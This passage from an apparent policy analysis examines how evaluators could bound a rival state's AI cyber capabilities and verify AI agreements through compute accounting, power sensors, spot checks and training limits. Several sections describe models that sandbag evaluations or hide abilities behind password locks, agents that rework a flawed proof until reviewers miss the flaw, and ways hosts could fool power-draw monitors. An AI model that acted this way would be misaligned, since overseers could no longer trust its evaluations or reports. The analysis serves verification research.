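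Astra's successes also suggest that its runs often repeat one another. It solved problems 1, 74 and 126 a total of 12 times, but on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found only seven distinct arguments. If failed runs overlap as much, a million of them would cover far fewer than a million approaches.

Agents that work together can avoid some of this repetition, but they create other problems. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent under pressure to satisfy reviewers sometimes rewrote a flawed proof until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw. In other cases, the agents kept disagreeing and their reasoning got worse with each round. Adding agents would not solve either problem without a reliable way to check the work. Lean can check formal proofs, but there is no equivalent tool for checking a plan for a military operation.

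### What these cases say about states

All the evidence here concerns companies, and even that record is incomplete. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Published gains therefore probably look larger and cheaper than typical ones.

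No comparable figures exist for governments. A major state could probably pay for a million runs, since $10 million is a small sum for a government. It could also hire engineers to build a scaffold like Google's, or use the internal system of a company in its territory. Private data and instruments might add abilities that no public test has measured. But none of this is evidence that any state has built such a system, or that it works better than the companies' own. A government might have the money and the weights but lack the chips to run 30,000 agents at once, or enough experts to judge what they produce.

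## Can an evaluator set an upper limit on a rival's full system?

An evaluator can set an upper limit if it gets at least as much performance out of the weights as the host could, or if it adds a margin that covers the difference. Nobody has shown that an evaluator could do either for an ability as broad as cyberattack when the host is a major state. A limit is more realistic for a narrow task, over a short period and at a stated budget, provided that neither the model nor the host holds back during the test.

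### The dominance condition

Let M be the evaluator's best score across all the scaffolds, tools and budgets it tries. M limits the host only if the evaluator's settings *dominate* the host's, meaning that for every setting the host could use, the evaluator tried one that does at least as well. In that case

Pmax(w) ≤ M.

For a lower bound, the host had to be able to use the evaluator's settings. Here the evaluator has to match the host's. If it falls short by no more than m points, the limit becomes

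Pmax(w) ≤ M + m,

and the host complies with an agreed limit θ if M + m is below θ. An evaluator who measures 30% under a limit of 50% therefore has to justify the claim that the host's better scaffold, private tools, larger budget and greater skill are together worth less than 20 points.

An evaluator needs skill to find the settings that get good results from a model. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then built a new scaffold, with which the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. An evaluator who had added a safety margin of 50 percentage points to the original score would still have underestimated what the model could do.

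Even developers, who know their own models and scaffolds better than any foreign evaluator does, are reluctant to claim an upper limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy of testing with the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The developer still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving.

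### A red team in place of the host

An evaluator can estimate what attackers could do with a model by hiring people to play them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. If the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers, its result sets an upper limit on what they could achieve. Evaluators can check this condition by comparing the two groups' labour and skills. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

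A state can hire more than 100 people and may develop methods it never publishes, whereas lone attackers and the red team learn from the same public research. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in their technical ability to draw out performance, knowledge of the subject and access to computation. An evaluator from a leading AI power could plausibly exceed a small country on all three. Neither of the two leading powers could safely assume that its red team was the better one.

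Redwood Research restricts its argument to fixed conditions. Without that restriction, the red team would have to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which might later improve the methods, and Redwood doubts that a developer could find such a substitute. It recommends testing under conditions that conservatively match current ones, then testing again as fine-tuning and scaffolding advance. This suits a company that keeps its model on secure servers, because the company can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. A host, however, already has the weights and can use a better scaffold as soon as its engineers finish it. A repeat test would reveal the improvement only if the evaluator had found something similar.

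METR (2024) proposed a check in its guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

The second team is worth funding. On ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator could have made METR's declaration in good faith after OpenAI's two changes, and Rodionov's simplest agent would have proved it wrong. If the second team finds nothing, the evaluator should be more confident in the limit, but probably not much more when the rival is a state, because both teams are likely to know the same published methods. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers could argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and one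 premise of that argument is a competitive red team. The paper warns that this could be hard to justify, because the team is unlikely to think of every strategy.

### Extending the curve

An evaluator could measure performance at small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones instead of matching the host's budget. AISI suggests that the field may need such methods because long runs are becoming expensive. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those two points rule out little about how the model would perform with a larger budget.

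A straight line through the two points on a logarithmic scale gains about 18 points per tenfold increase:

S(b) = 30 + 17.9 · log₁₀(b / 50 million).

The line reaches 100% at about 410 billion tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, and at that rate 410 billion tokens would cost about $82,000. Some runs ended early, so a full 50 million tokens may cost more. But none of AISI's runs could have cost more than $60, and even at $60 per 50 million tokens, the total is about $490,000. At a budget of $10 million, the line gives an impossible success rate of 137%.

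The curve must therefore bend somewhere below $10 million, but the two points do not show where. The table compares the straight line with two S-shaped curves through the same points. One rises towards 100%, and the other levels off at 35%, as it would if the model could never do the remaining tasks.

| Tokens | Approximate cost | Straight line | S-curve towards 100% | S-curve towards 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
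| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | $100 | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | 66% | 90% | 35% |
| 50 trillion | $10 million | Over 100% | Nearly 100% | 35% |

A test at 500 million tokens would distinguish these three curves. Each run would cost about $100, and the test would need enough runs to measure the rate. But a result near 35% would not prove that the curve stays flat over the next five orders of magnitude. The model might need 10 billion tokens to solve another group of tasks, or a different scaffold might make the curve rise again.

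There is evidence that improvement does slow over long runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions from four agent systems on four benchmarks as the budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. All the systems kept improving, but each tenfold increase in budget eventually brought a smaller gain. Several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at small budgets, but in the pooled results all were gaining less than that at the largest budgets.

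A host could achieve the 400-point rate by running independent sessions from scratch. If eleven sessions are equally likely to produce the best solution, a group of ten will contain it ten times as often as the remaining session, which equals a 400-point lead. A host whose long run is slowing down can therefore switch to many separate sessions and keep gaining 400 points per tenfold increase, if it can recognise the best result. However, the rating reflects only which solution is better, not by how much, so the best of a thousand could be barely better than the best of a hundred.

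Extrapolating from repeated tries has a similar problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* points out that researchers commonly fit a curve of a chosen shape to the results and use it to estimate the success rate at larger numbers of tries. The estimate then depends partly on the choice of shape, which adds information beyond what the tries provided.

For a single task, an evaluator who collects enough failures doesn't need to choose a shape. If R independent runs all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success in one run is below about 3/R, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 failures, the chance is below 0.1%, and a host that makes 100 runs in the same set-up has less than a 10% chance of any success. At $10 a run, the evaluator spends $30,000 to set this limit on an operation that costs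 the host $1,000. Setting the same limit on a million runs would take about 30 million failures and $300 million.

### A margin for what the evaluator missed

The evaluator could instead accept that it will fall short of the host and estimate by how much. METR (2024) included this step in an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy. The evaluator measures a score, adjusts it for a stated number of months of further elicitation or for a larger model, and compares the result with the threshold.

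If later methods add at most g points a month, a score of M supports an upper limit of θ for (θ − M)/g months. For example, if a model scores 35%, the limit is 50% and later methods add up to 3 points a month, the evaluator would need to test again within five months. This assumes that the evaluator could get as high a score from the model as the host could at the time of the test. If the host was already 15 points ahead, the score did not support the limit even then.

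Past experiments give very different values for the margin. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks with 500,000 tokens each. OpenAI's training after the main run raised the success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR's work on prompts, tools and a model to rate proposed actions raised it to 38%, though that further gain could have been due to chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that further dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, but still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's API, and its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities.

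*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The paper forecast that by January 2026 leading models would reach 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. The forecast did not allow for growth in inference computation.

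Later results did not fit the forecast gap of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored roughly 77% with both the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold and the more complex OpenHands, which added less than a point. These tests had different limits from those of Pimpale and colleagues, and OpenHands may not have been the best scaffold available. But on these tasks, an evaluator who added the old 29-point margin for the scaffold would have allowed too much, and one who relied on the low forecast would have underestimated the model's score with a simple scaffold by over 20 points.

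On other tasks, the same margin would have been too small. The table adds several measured or illustrative gains to a hypothetical score of 20%.

| Source of the margin | Gain in points | Upper limit for a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 | 8 | 28% |
| AISI's illustration, 2 to 50 million tokens | 25 | 45% |
| Starace, Claude Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA questions | 28 | 48% |
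| Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra at low effort, two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses | 80 | 100% |

If the agreed limit were 50%, the host would pass under every margin except the last. A host could also improve its scaffold and budget together, and if the gains of 25 and 28 points added up, they would raise the upper limit to 73%. Adding points is a crude method, and a margin measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

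Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to forecast how fast such gains accumulate by extending the 2023 survey of post-training improvements by Davidson and colleagues and looking for a trend in compute-equivalent gain. They called their estimates "very rough" and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different techniques combine. Three techniques, each equivalent to five times the training computation, would together be equivalent to 125 times if their effects multiplied, but only five times if all three corrected the same errors. Eli and Joel also wanted direct tests of dangerous abilities, because an average across ordinary tasks may not apply to them.

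Even a well-founded margin is useful only if the evaluator knows the test conditions behind the score it is added to. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, observes that a capability claim reported without its elicitation conditions is a claim about one test configuration. An evaluator cannot tell how much to add to a published score of 20% without knowing whether the model had tools, how many tokens it could use and how many tries it got.

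### A deliberately generous test

An evaluator that cannot reproduce the host's advantages can give the model substitutes for them. It might hint at the method, tell the model whether each answer is correct, or complete some steps in advance. For the calendar bug, the evaluator could open the file with the month lengths and point out that 1900 was not a leap year. If the model still cannot write the fix, a better file search or retrieval system would probably not have helped.

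Write Pgen for the score with this help. If the help is worth at least as much as everything the host could add, then

P(w, s₁, t₁, b₁) ≤ Pmax(w) ≤ Pgen(w).

Suppose a model scores 12% in an ordinary test and 46% in a generous one. The host complies if the agreed limit is 60% and is in breach if it is 10%. If the limit is 30%, the two tests don't show whether the host complies. The generous score alone cannot prove a breach, because the hints may have supplied a skill the model lacks.

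METR's guidelines include a version of this approach. Evaluators sort failures by cause and either fix the *spurious* ones or count them as successes. Spurious failures include refusals, instructions that the scaffold cut off by mistake, and answers the model submitted without checking despite having plenty of tokens left. Evaluators leave *real* failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, in the score if honest attempts to fix them have not worked.

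Better scaffolds can fix failures that once counted as real. METR's 2024 list of real failures included trouble using earlier information and trouble compressing a long record to fit the context window. On ARC-AGI-3, harnesses that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction turned many failures of this sort into successes. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on a state's system should therefore be more generous than METR's guidelines require, and count a failure as real only when no plausible scaffold could supply what was missing.

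If a model fails even with feedback on correctness, as in one of the conditions McFadyen and colleagues tested, the lack of a checker is not the only reason it fails. Feedback on intermediate steps helps even more. In the earlier example of 20 decisions, it cut an infeasible search to about 200 tries.

Solved steps can also make a limit much cheaper to establish. If qᵢ is the chance of completing step i once all the steps before it are done, the chance of completing a whole attack with n steps is

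q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ,

which cannot be greater than the smallest q. The evaluator can therefore concentrate on the step that seems hardest. To find out why GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, for example, an evaluator could start the model in a network where someone has already completed the first 11 steps and ask only for the twelfth. If 3,000 independent tries all failed, the chance of completing the full attack by that route would be below 0.1%. If each try took 2 million tokens instead of the 100 million allowed for a full run, the experiment would use a fiftieth of the tokens.

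The limit applies only to that route, however. The host might find a way around step 12, write a program that performs it, or have a person do it. An agreement limited to attacks without human help would exclude the last option but not the other two.

Evaluators must also keep the hints general, because hints written for the final tasks could give away the answers and push Pgen so high that it excludes nothing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that does not include China. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Prompts fitted too closely to the tuning tasks can lower performance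 on the final ones, which would make the limit too low. The guidance leaves most questions about agents to other documents and does not cover how to interpret results.

### A model or host that holds back

All these methods rely on the model's test performance, so they fail if the model deliberately underperforms. A red team's best score would be too low, and so would the points from which an evaluator extends the curve. A margin sized for honest mistakes would be too small for a model that hides most of its ability. A sandbagging model can even fail a generous test by ignoring the hints, and 3,000 such failures are not independent evidence because they all have the same cause.

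Mahran proves that an exact imitation of a weaker model is undetectable, and harder questions and richer scaffolds do not get around this. A more discerning evaluator might catch an imperfect imitation, and several evaluators who notice different things can together be more discerning than the best of them. On his account, anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

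An evaluator with the weights can also try to train the sandbagging away. Redwood Research thinks a few examples may be enough if the model is following a simple rule such as "do badly on dangerous tests", much as a little training removes refusals. But the model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most, and those tasks might not appear in the training set. Training on human demonstrations also cannot teach the model to reveal an ability that no human has. Adding random noise to the weights has exposed sandbagging in published experiments, but Mahran predicts that the effect will be smaller on tasks that need more layers of processing.

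Signs of sandbagging are easy to miss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that it may notice this without saying so.

The host can cause the same problem even if the model isn't scheming. It could train the model to fail at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. METR suggests that evaluators build such a *password-locked* model themselves and test whether their procedure can recover the hidden ability. Redwood Research points out that this shows only that the procedure works on the kinds of locks someone thought to build, and for abilities the builders could already observe. The host could also hand over the weights of a weaker model, and the evaluator might then set a sound limit on a system the host does not use.

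### Claims narrow enough to bound

If the host and the model do cooperate, whether an evaluator can support the claim depends largely on its wording. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written for developers who want to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, ties each claim to a particular attacker, way of causing harm and target. The developer then chooses simpler tasks that stand in for the attack, and must explain why failing them is enough evidence that the model can't carry it out.

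An evaluator could claim, for example, that over the next three months, 100 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, in any of ten named scaffolds, would have less than a 10% chance of completing a specific attack on a specific copy of a network. The evaluator could support this claim with 3,000 failed runs in each scaffold, at a total cost of about $300,000. The claim doesn't cover an eleventh scaffold, so the evaluator would need a margin or a generous test to account for one. The three-month period limits how many new methods could appear, and the single target lets the evaluator list the likely routes and tools.

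No number of failures would be enough to support an upper limit that covered all cyberattacks for several years at any budget. The evaluator would have to choose tasks that represent every target and every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of, and foresee how scaffolds will improve. A limit on work without quick feedback is somewhat easier to support at large budgets, because extra inference added almost nothing on the medical questions that McFadyen and colleagues tested. Even then, the host might have a private source of feedback, such as a laboratory or a panel of doctors.

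A model far below the threshold is also easier to clear, because an evaluator can add a large margin to the measured result and still stay under the threshold. METR proposed a deliberately cautious rule of this type in 2024. If a model's time horizon under METR's protocol was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that possessing or releasing the model, or training a successor with four times the effective computation, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. AISI's recent estimates for the strongest models on cyber tasks, made with a different method, range from 2 to 14 hours depending on the token budget, so a rule like METR's would no longer clear the models that matter most in a dispute between leading states.

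## What could an agreement check besides the model?

An agreement could also cover the scaffold, tools and inference budget that a host uses with its model. A large inference budget is the hardest of these to hide because it needs chips, electricity and buildings. A scaffold may be only about 100 lines of code, like mini-SWE-agent, and an engineer can copy, conceal or improve it in a day.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion of its weights to process each token, with about two arithmetic operations per weight. A cyber run of 50 million tokens then takes about 10¹⁹ operations, and a million runs take 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. That estimate is for training, and inference often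 uses chips less efficiently, so the table may overstate the number of runs. The last column gives the draft's assessment of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| Cluster | Runs per week | Time for a million runs | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | About 1,000 | 20 years | Challenging |
| 1,000 H100s | About 60,000 | 4 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | About 600,000 | 12 days | Probably fairly easy |

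Control over large clusters could therefore prevent the million-run operation, but it would not prevent a thousand runs a week on 16 chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A host might declare that none of its AI systems can break into a corporate network and take control of it without human help. Each measure below would give an evaluator different evidence about that declaration.

### Testing the host's own system

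The evaluator could bring a sealed copy of a network to the host's premises and ask the host to attack the network with its full system. The evaluator would not need to read the scaffold or the host's private data, because it could judge the attack by whether it reached its target. A success would disprove the declaration. A failure would be more informative than the model failing in the evaluator's own scaffold, if the host had connected its best system and let it work properly.

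The host has a reason not to connect its full system to the test network. It could remove a tool, shorten the model's record of its work or connect an older model. Both sides would also risk revealing secrets. The test network might show which weaknesses the evaluator knows about, and the host's system might use an unpublished method of attack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of verification methods by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a way to check that the host is testing the system it normally uses. A protected area of the chip computes a *hash* of the weights and code, a short value that changes if any part of them changes. The chip signs the hash with a secret key, and inspectors compare the hash from the test with one from ordinary use. Neither side has to show the other its files. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved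 in theory for basic evaluations but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state.

Fingerprints suit weights better than scaffolds. A host may keep the same weights for months, but every improvement to its scaffold produces a new fingerprint. The survey also proposes secure records of changes, which could show that a model differs only slightly from the one inspectors tested. But a small change to a scaffold can have a large effect. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.

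### Watching the host's evaluations

The host could instead run its own evaluations while inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart think self-reported results provide very little confidence on their own, and suggest adding observers. Inspectors could see how many attempts the host made, how many tokens it allowed and why each run ended.

Inspectors could learn more from the host's other records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose inspections of AI developers that combine staff interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. If the system solved 60% of similar exercises in the host's internal tests but only 20% in front of inspectors, the host would have to explain the difference. To avoid this, the host could conceal code or move the work to an organisation it had not registered as an AI developer.

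Inspectors who see enough to judge an evaluation may also see trade or military secrets. Scher and Thiergart mention one arrangement in which inspectors would live on site and have limited communication with their home country. Even then, inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the host runs.

Both kinds of test need evidence that the host has drawn out the system's real ability. Scher and Thiergart call this "proof of sufficient capability elicitation", which would show that an evaluation is reliable even if the developer or the model itself is deliberately underperforming. They suggest that it may require proof of how the host trained and ran the model, which could expose training meant to make the model fail. But they give no procedure for producing it, and warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems. If the model held back on its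 own, accurate training records would not prove that the evaluation was reliable.

Another of their ideas is an "evaluations bot" that both states build and trust. It could fine-tune the host's model, try many scaffolds and report only the result, so that no foreign official handles the weights. This would remove much of the conflict between access and secrecy, but the bot would have to be good at drawing out the model's capabilities and resistant to tampering by either state.

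### Declared scaffolds and spot checks

The host could list the scaffolds, tools and budgets it uses with its strongest models, and keep a record of every call. Inspectors would choose some of these records and run the same inputs through the same weights.

Small numerical differences complicate this check because they can make the same model produce different text on a second run. To handle this, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the host's tokens with those from a trusted copy that starts from the same random seed. The shared seed leaves few valid outputs, so the host has little room to use a different model or alter the answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact output on four types of Nvidia chip, so the check becomes pass or fail and the host can't dismiss a mismatch as noise.

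With records of a complete run, inspectors could also see what the scaffold placed in the model's context after each step, when it retried and which tools it called. They could not always reproduce what the tools returned, since a website may have changed or a laboratory sample may be gone. The records would also contain the host's prompts and results, which may be more sensitive than the scaffold. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest repeating work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.

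Spot checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If a share f of the host's records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The chance drops to 0.03% if the host has falsified only one record in a million. These checks would miss a secret attack scaffold that the host runs on undeclared chips, because there would be no record of it to check.

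Caparelli Piochi proposes that AI providers declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log full reasoning for high-risk uses. Signed specifications and audit logs would support the declaration. An agent's scaffold can make hundreds of calls, so a limit on each call is too weak. The host in the example would need to declare a total budget for each operation, including all parallel attempts.

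### Counting the host's inference

An evaluator can try to check a total budget by *compute accounting*, which compares all the computation that the host's chips performed with the amount its declared work explains. Ideally the declared uses would add up to 100%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). If the chips performed C operations in a week, inspectors confirmed D of them, and one attack run takes q, the host could have made at most

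(C − D) / q

secret runs on those chips.

By the earlier estimate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about 600,000 runs a week. If inspectors account for 99% of its capacity, the rest is enough for 6,000 runs a week, and if they account for 95%, it is enough for 30,000. An honest host could also leave some capacity unaccounted for, because chips do not always work efficiently. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a host declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

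Accounting would make a test of the full system more useful, because the evaluator would know how many secret attempts the test has to cover. Suppose the host could make 6,000 unexplained runs a week. To be 95% confident that the chance of any of those runs succeeding is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 170,000 independent test runs, all of them failures. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would cost $1.7 million. Covering three months would take about 2.2 million failures and $22 million. A government could pay for either, but the result would apply only to the scaffold and network in the test.

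Outside sensors could help check the accounts without revealing what the host is working on. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives a method for deriving an upper limit on hidden computation from a record of power use. Most experiments, however, have been about distinguishing training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip's power draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

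In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran inference. The monitor looked for later signals that did not match these recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment used a small model, and Kimpson did not test a host that adapts its disguise to evade the detector.

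A host could also tamper with the recordings of permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. Testing it with a known example of ordinary training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still detected that.

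*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports catching at least 87% of training runs over a day in simulated data for a whole data centre, even with the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, the host also needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result when using that disguise.

These methods solve only part of the problem for the cyber declaration because they treat inference as permitted work, and a chip running a secret attack is doing inference, just like a chip answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart's survey also describes a proposal to restrict the data connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient but deliberately leave enough capacity for text inference. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify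 that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference computation.

A cap on all inference would limit the host's secret runs, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial use. An agreement could instead confine the strongest models to a few monitored data centres and cap their inference there. The evaluator would then have to know where every copy of the weights was, because a copy on a hidden cluster would be outside both the cap and the accounts.

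Finding such clusters may be the weakest part of the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that, as violations come to need less computation, detection of hidden capacity would fail first. It reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Less than 1% of those would fill a 10,000-chip cluster. This does not show that anyone is hiding chips, but current records could not rule it out.

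### MIRI's training limits

An agreement could also limit the training of new models to a level low enough to account for later gains from inference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes three limits, all measured in arithmetic operations.

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | No new training run above it | Slightly below DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴; leaves a buffer for better algorithms |
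| 10²³ | No post-training run above it on existing models | Many existing weights are already public, but large changes to them are preventable |
| 10²² | Above it, training needs approval and inspectors on site | 16 H100s need about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident |

Clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. A smaller cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would review the host's training code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A host could try to evade the limits with hidden chips or by dividing a large run among many small clusters.

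These limits would do little to test the cyber declaration. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and the draft would let countries keep running them. A host could give one of these models a better scaffold and a larger inference budget without crossing a training limit. With approval, it could also train the model further, using up to 10²³ operations. That is 1% of the original training compute for a model that took 10²⁵ operations, and many of the post-training improvements in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues required less than 1%.

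It is unclear whether the draft's separate restrictions on research would cover a new scaffold. The draft's notes list better inference algorithms among the advances to prevent, but the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting.

For new models, the limit needs a margin. Suppose models trained with D operations can complete the attack at an ordinary inference budget. If a host can spend k orders of magnitude more on inference, and r of these replace one order of magnitude of training, the limit should be no higher than

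D / 10^(k/r).

If D is 10²⁶ and the host can use 1,000 times the ordinary budget, k is 3. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4, the limit would be about 7 × 10²³, slightly below MIRI's strict limit. At the corrected rate of 1.2 it would be about 3 × 10²³, and at a rate of 2 it would be about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI's limit would be too high at the first two rates. The calculation assumes that the exchange works over the whole range, and there is little evidence that it does.

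Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI concludes that training limits remain useful but should leave a margin for the jump in capability from inference. That margin would shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would be gone in about two years, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

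### Repeated tests and sudden inspections

An agreement could require a new test at fixed intervals and whenever the host changes the system's weights, scaffold, tools or budget. The host would have to report those changes, but it could delay a report or call a major improvement routine maintenance. Tests on fixed dates don't depend on the host's reports, but they leave gaps. With a test every three months, a system that crosses the limit at a random time would operate for six weeks on average before the next test, far longer than a cyber operation might take. Each new test would also expose more of the evaluator's tasks.

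Repeated tests are better for tracking how fast capabilities are improving. The technical body in MIRI's draft could require evaluations of newly trained models, and the draft's notes say the body should also monitor progress in elicitation, such as a new prompting method that might make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. Evaluators could keep one public model as a reference and test it every few months with the best public scaffolds. Since the weights would stay the same, a rise in its score would show how much scaffolds, tools and budgets had added. A host's private methods might still be ahead of the public ones.

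Inspections at short notice could fill some of the gaps. Wasil and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections of suspected sites, and to New START, which provided for 18 inspections a year between the United States and Russia. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection would need the approval of every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

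A host could not easily remove 10,000 chips from a building in 24 hours, particularly if foreign officials were searching departing vehicles, as the draft permits. But it could delete a scaffold in seconds and keep a copy elsewhere, so inspectors would find the hardware but not the program that made the system dangerous.

Insiders might reveal what inspectors cannot find. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure reporting channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers, citing three people who shared $83 million after reporting misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. But a host can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping its team small, and a scaffold needs far fewer people than a data centre. Foreign intelligence services might infer a system's abilities from its use in the world, but Scher and Thiergart warn that cyber operations may be among the hardest uses to detect.

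Together, these measures could support a narrower declaration that the host's known system, with its current scaffold, cannot complete the attack in a stated number of runs, and that its monitored data centres have little capacity for more runs. The main remaining risk would be a copy of the weights running in a secret scaffold on a small, hidden cluster. The US-China dialogue includes a plan to exchange testing practices, but no way to verify either side's claims.
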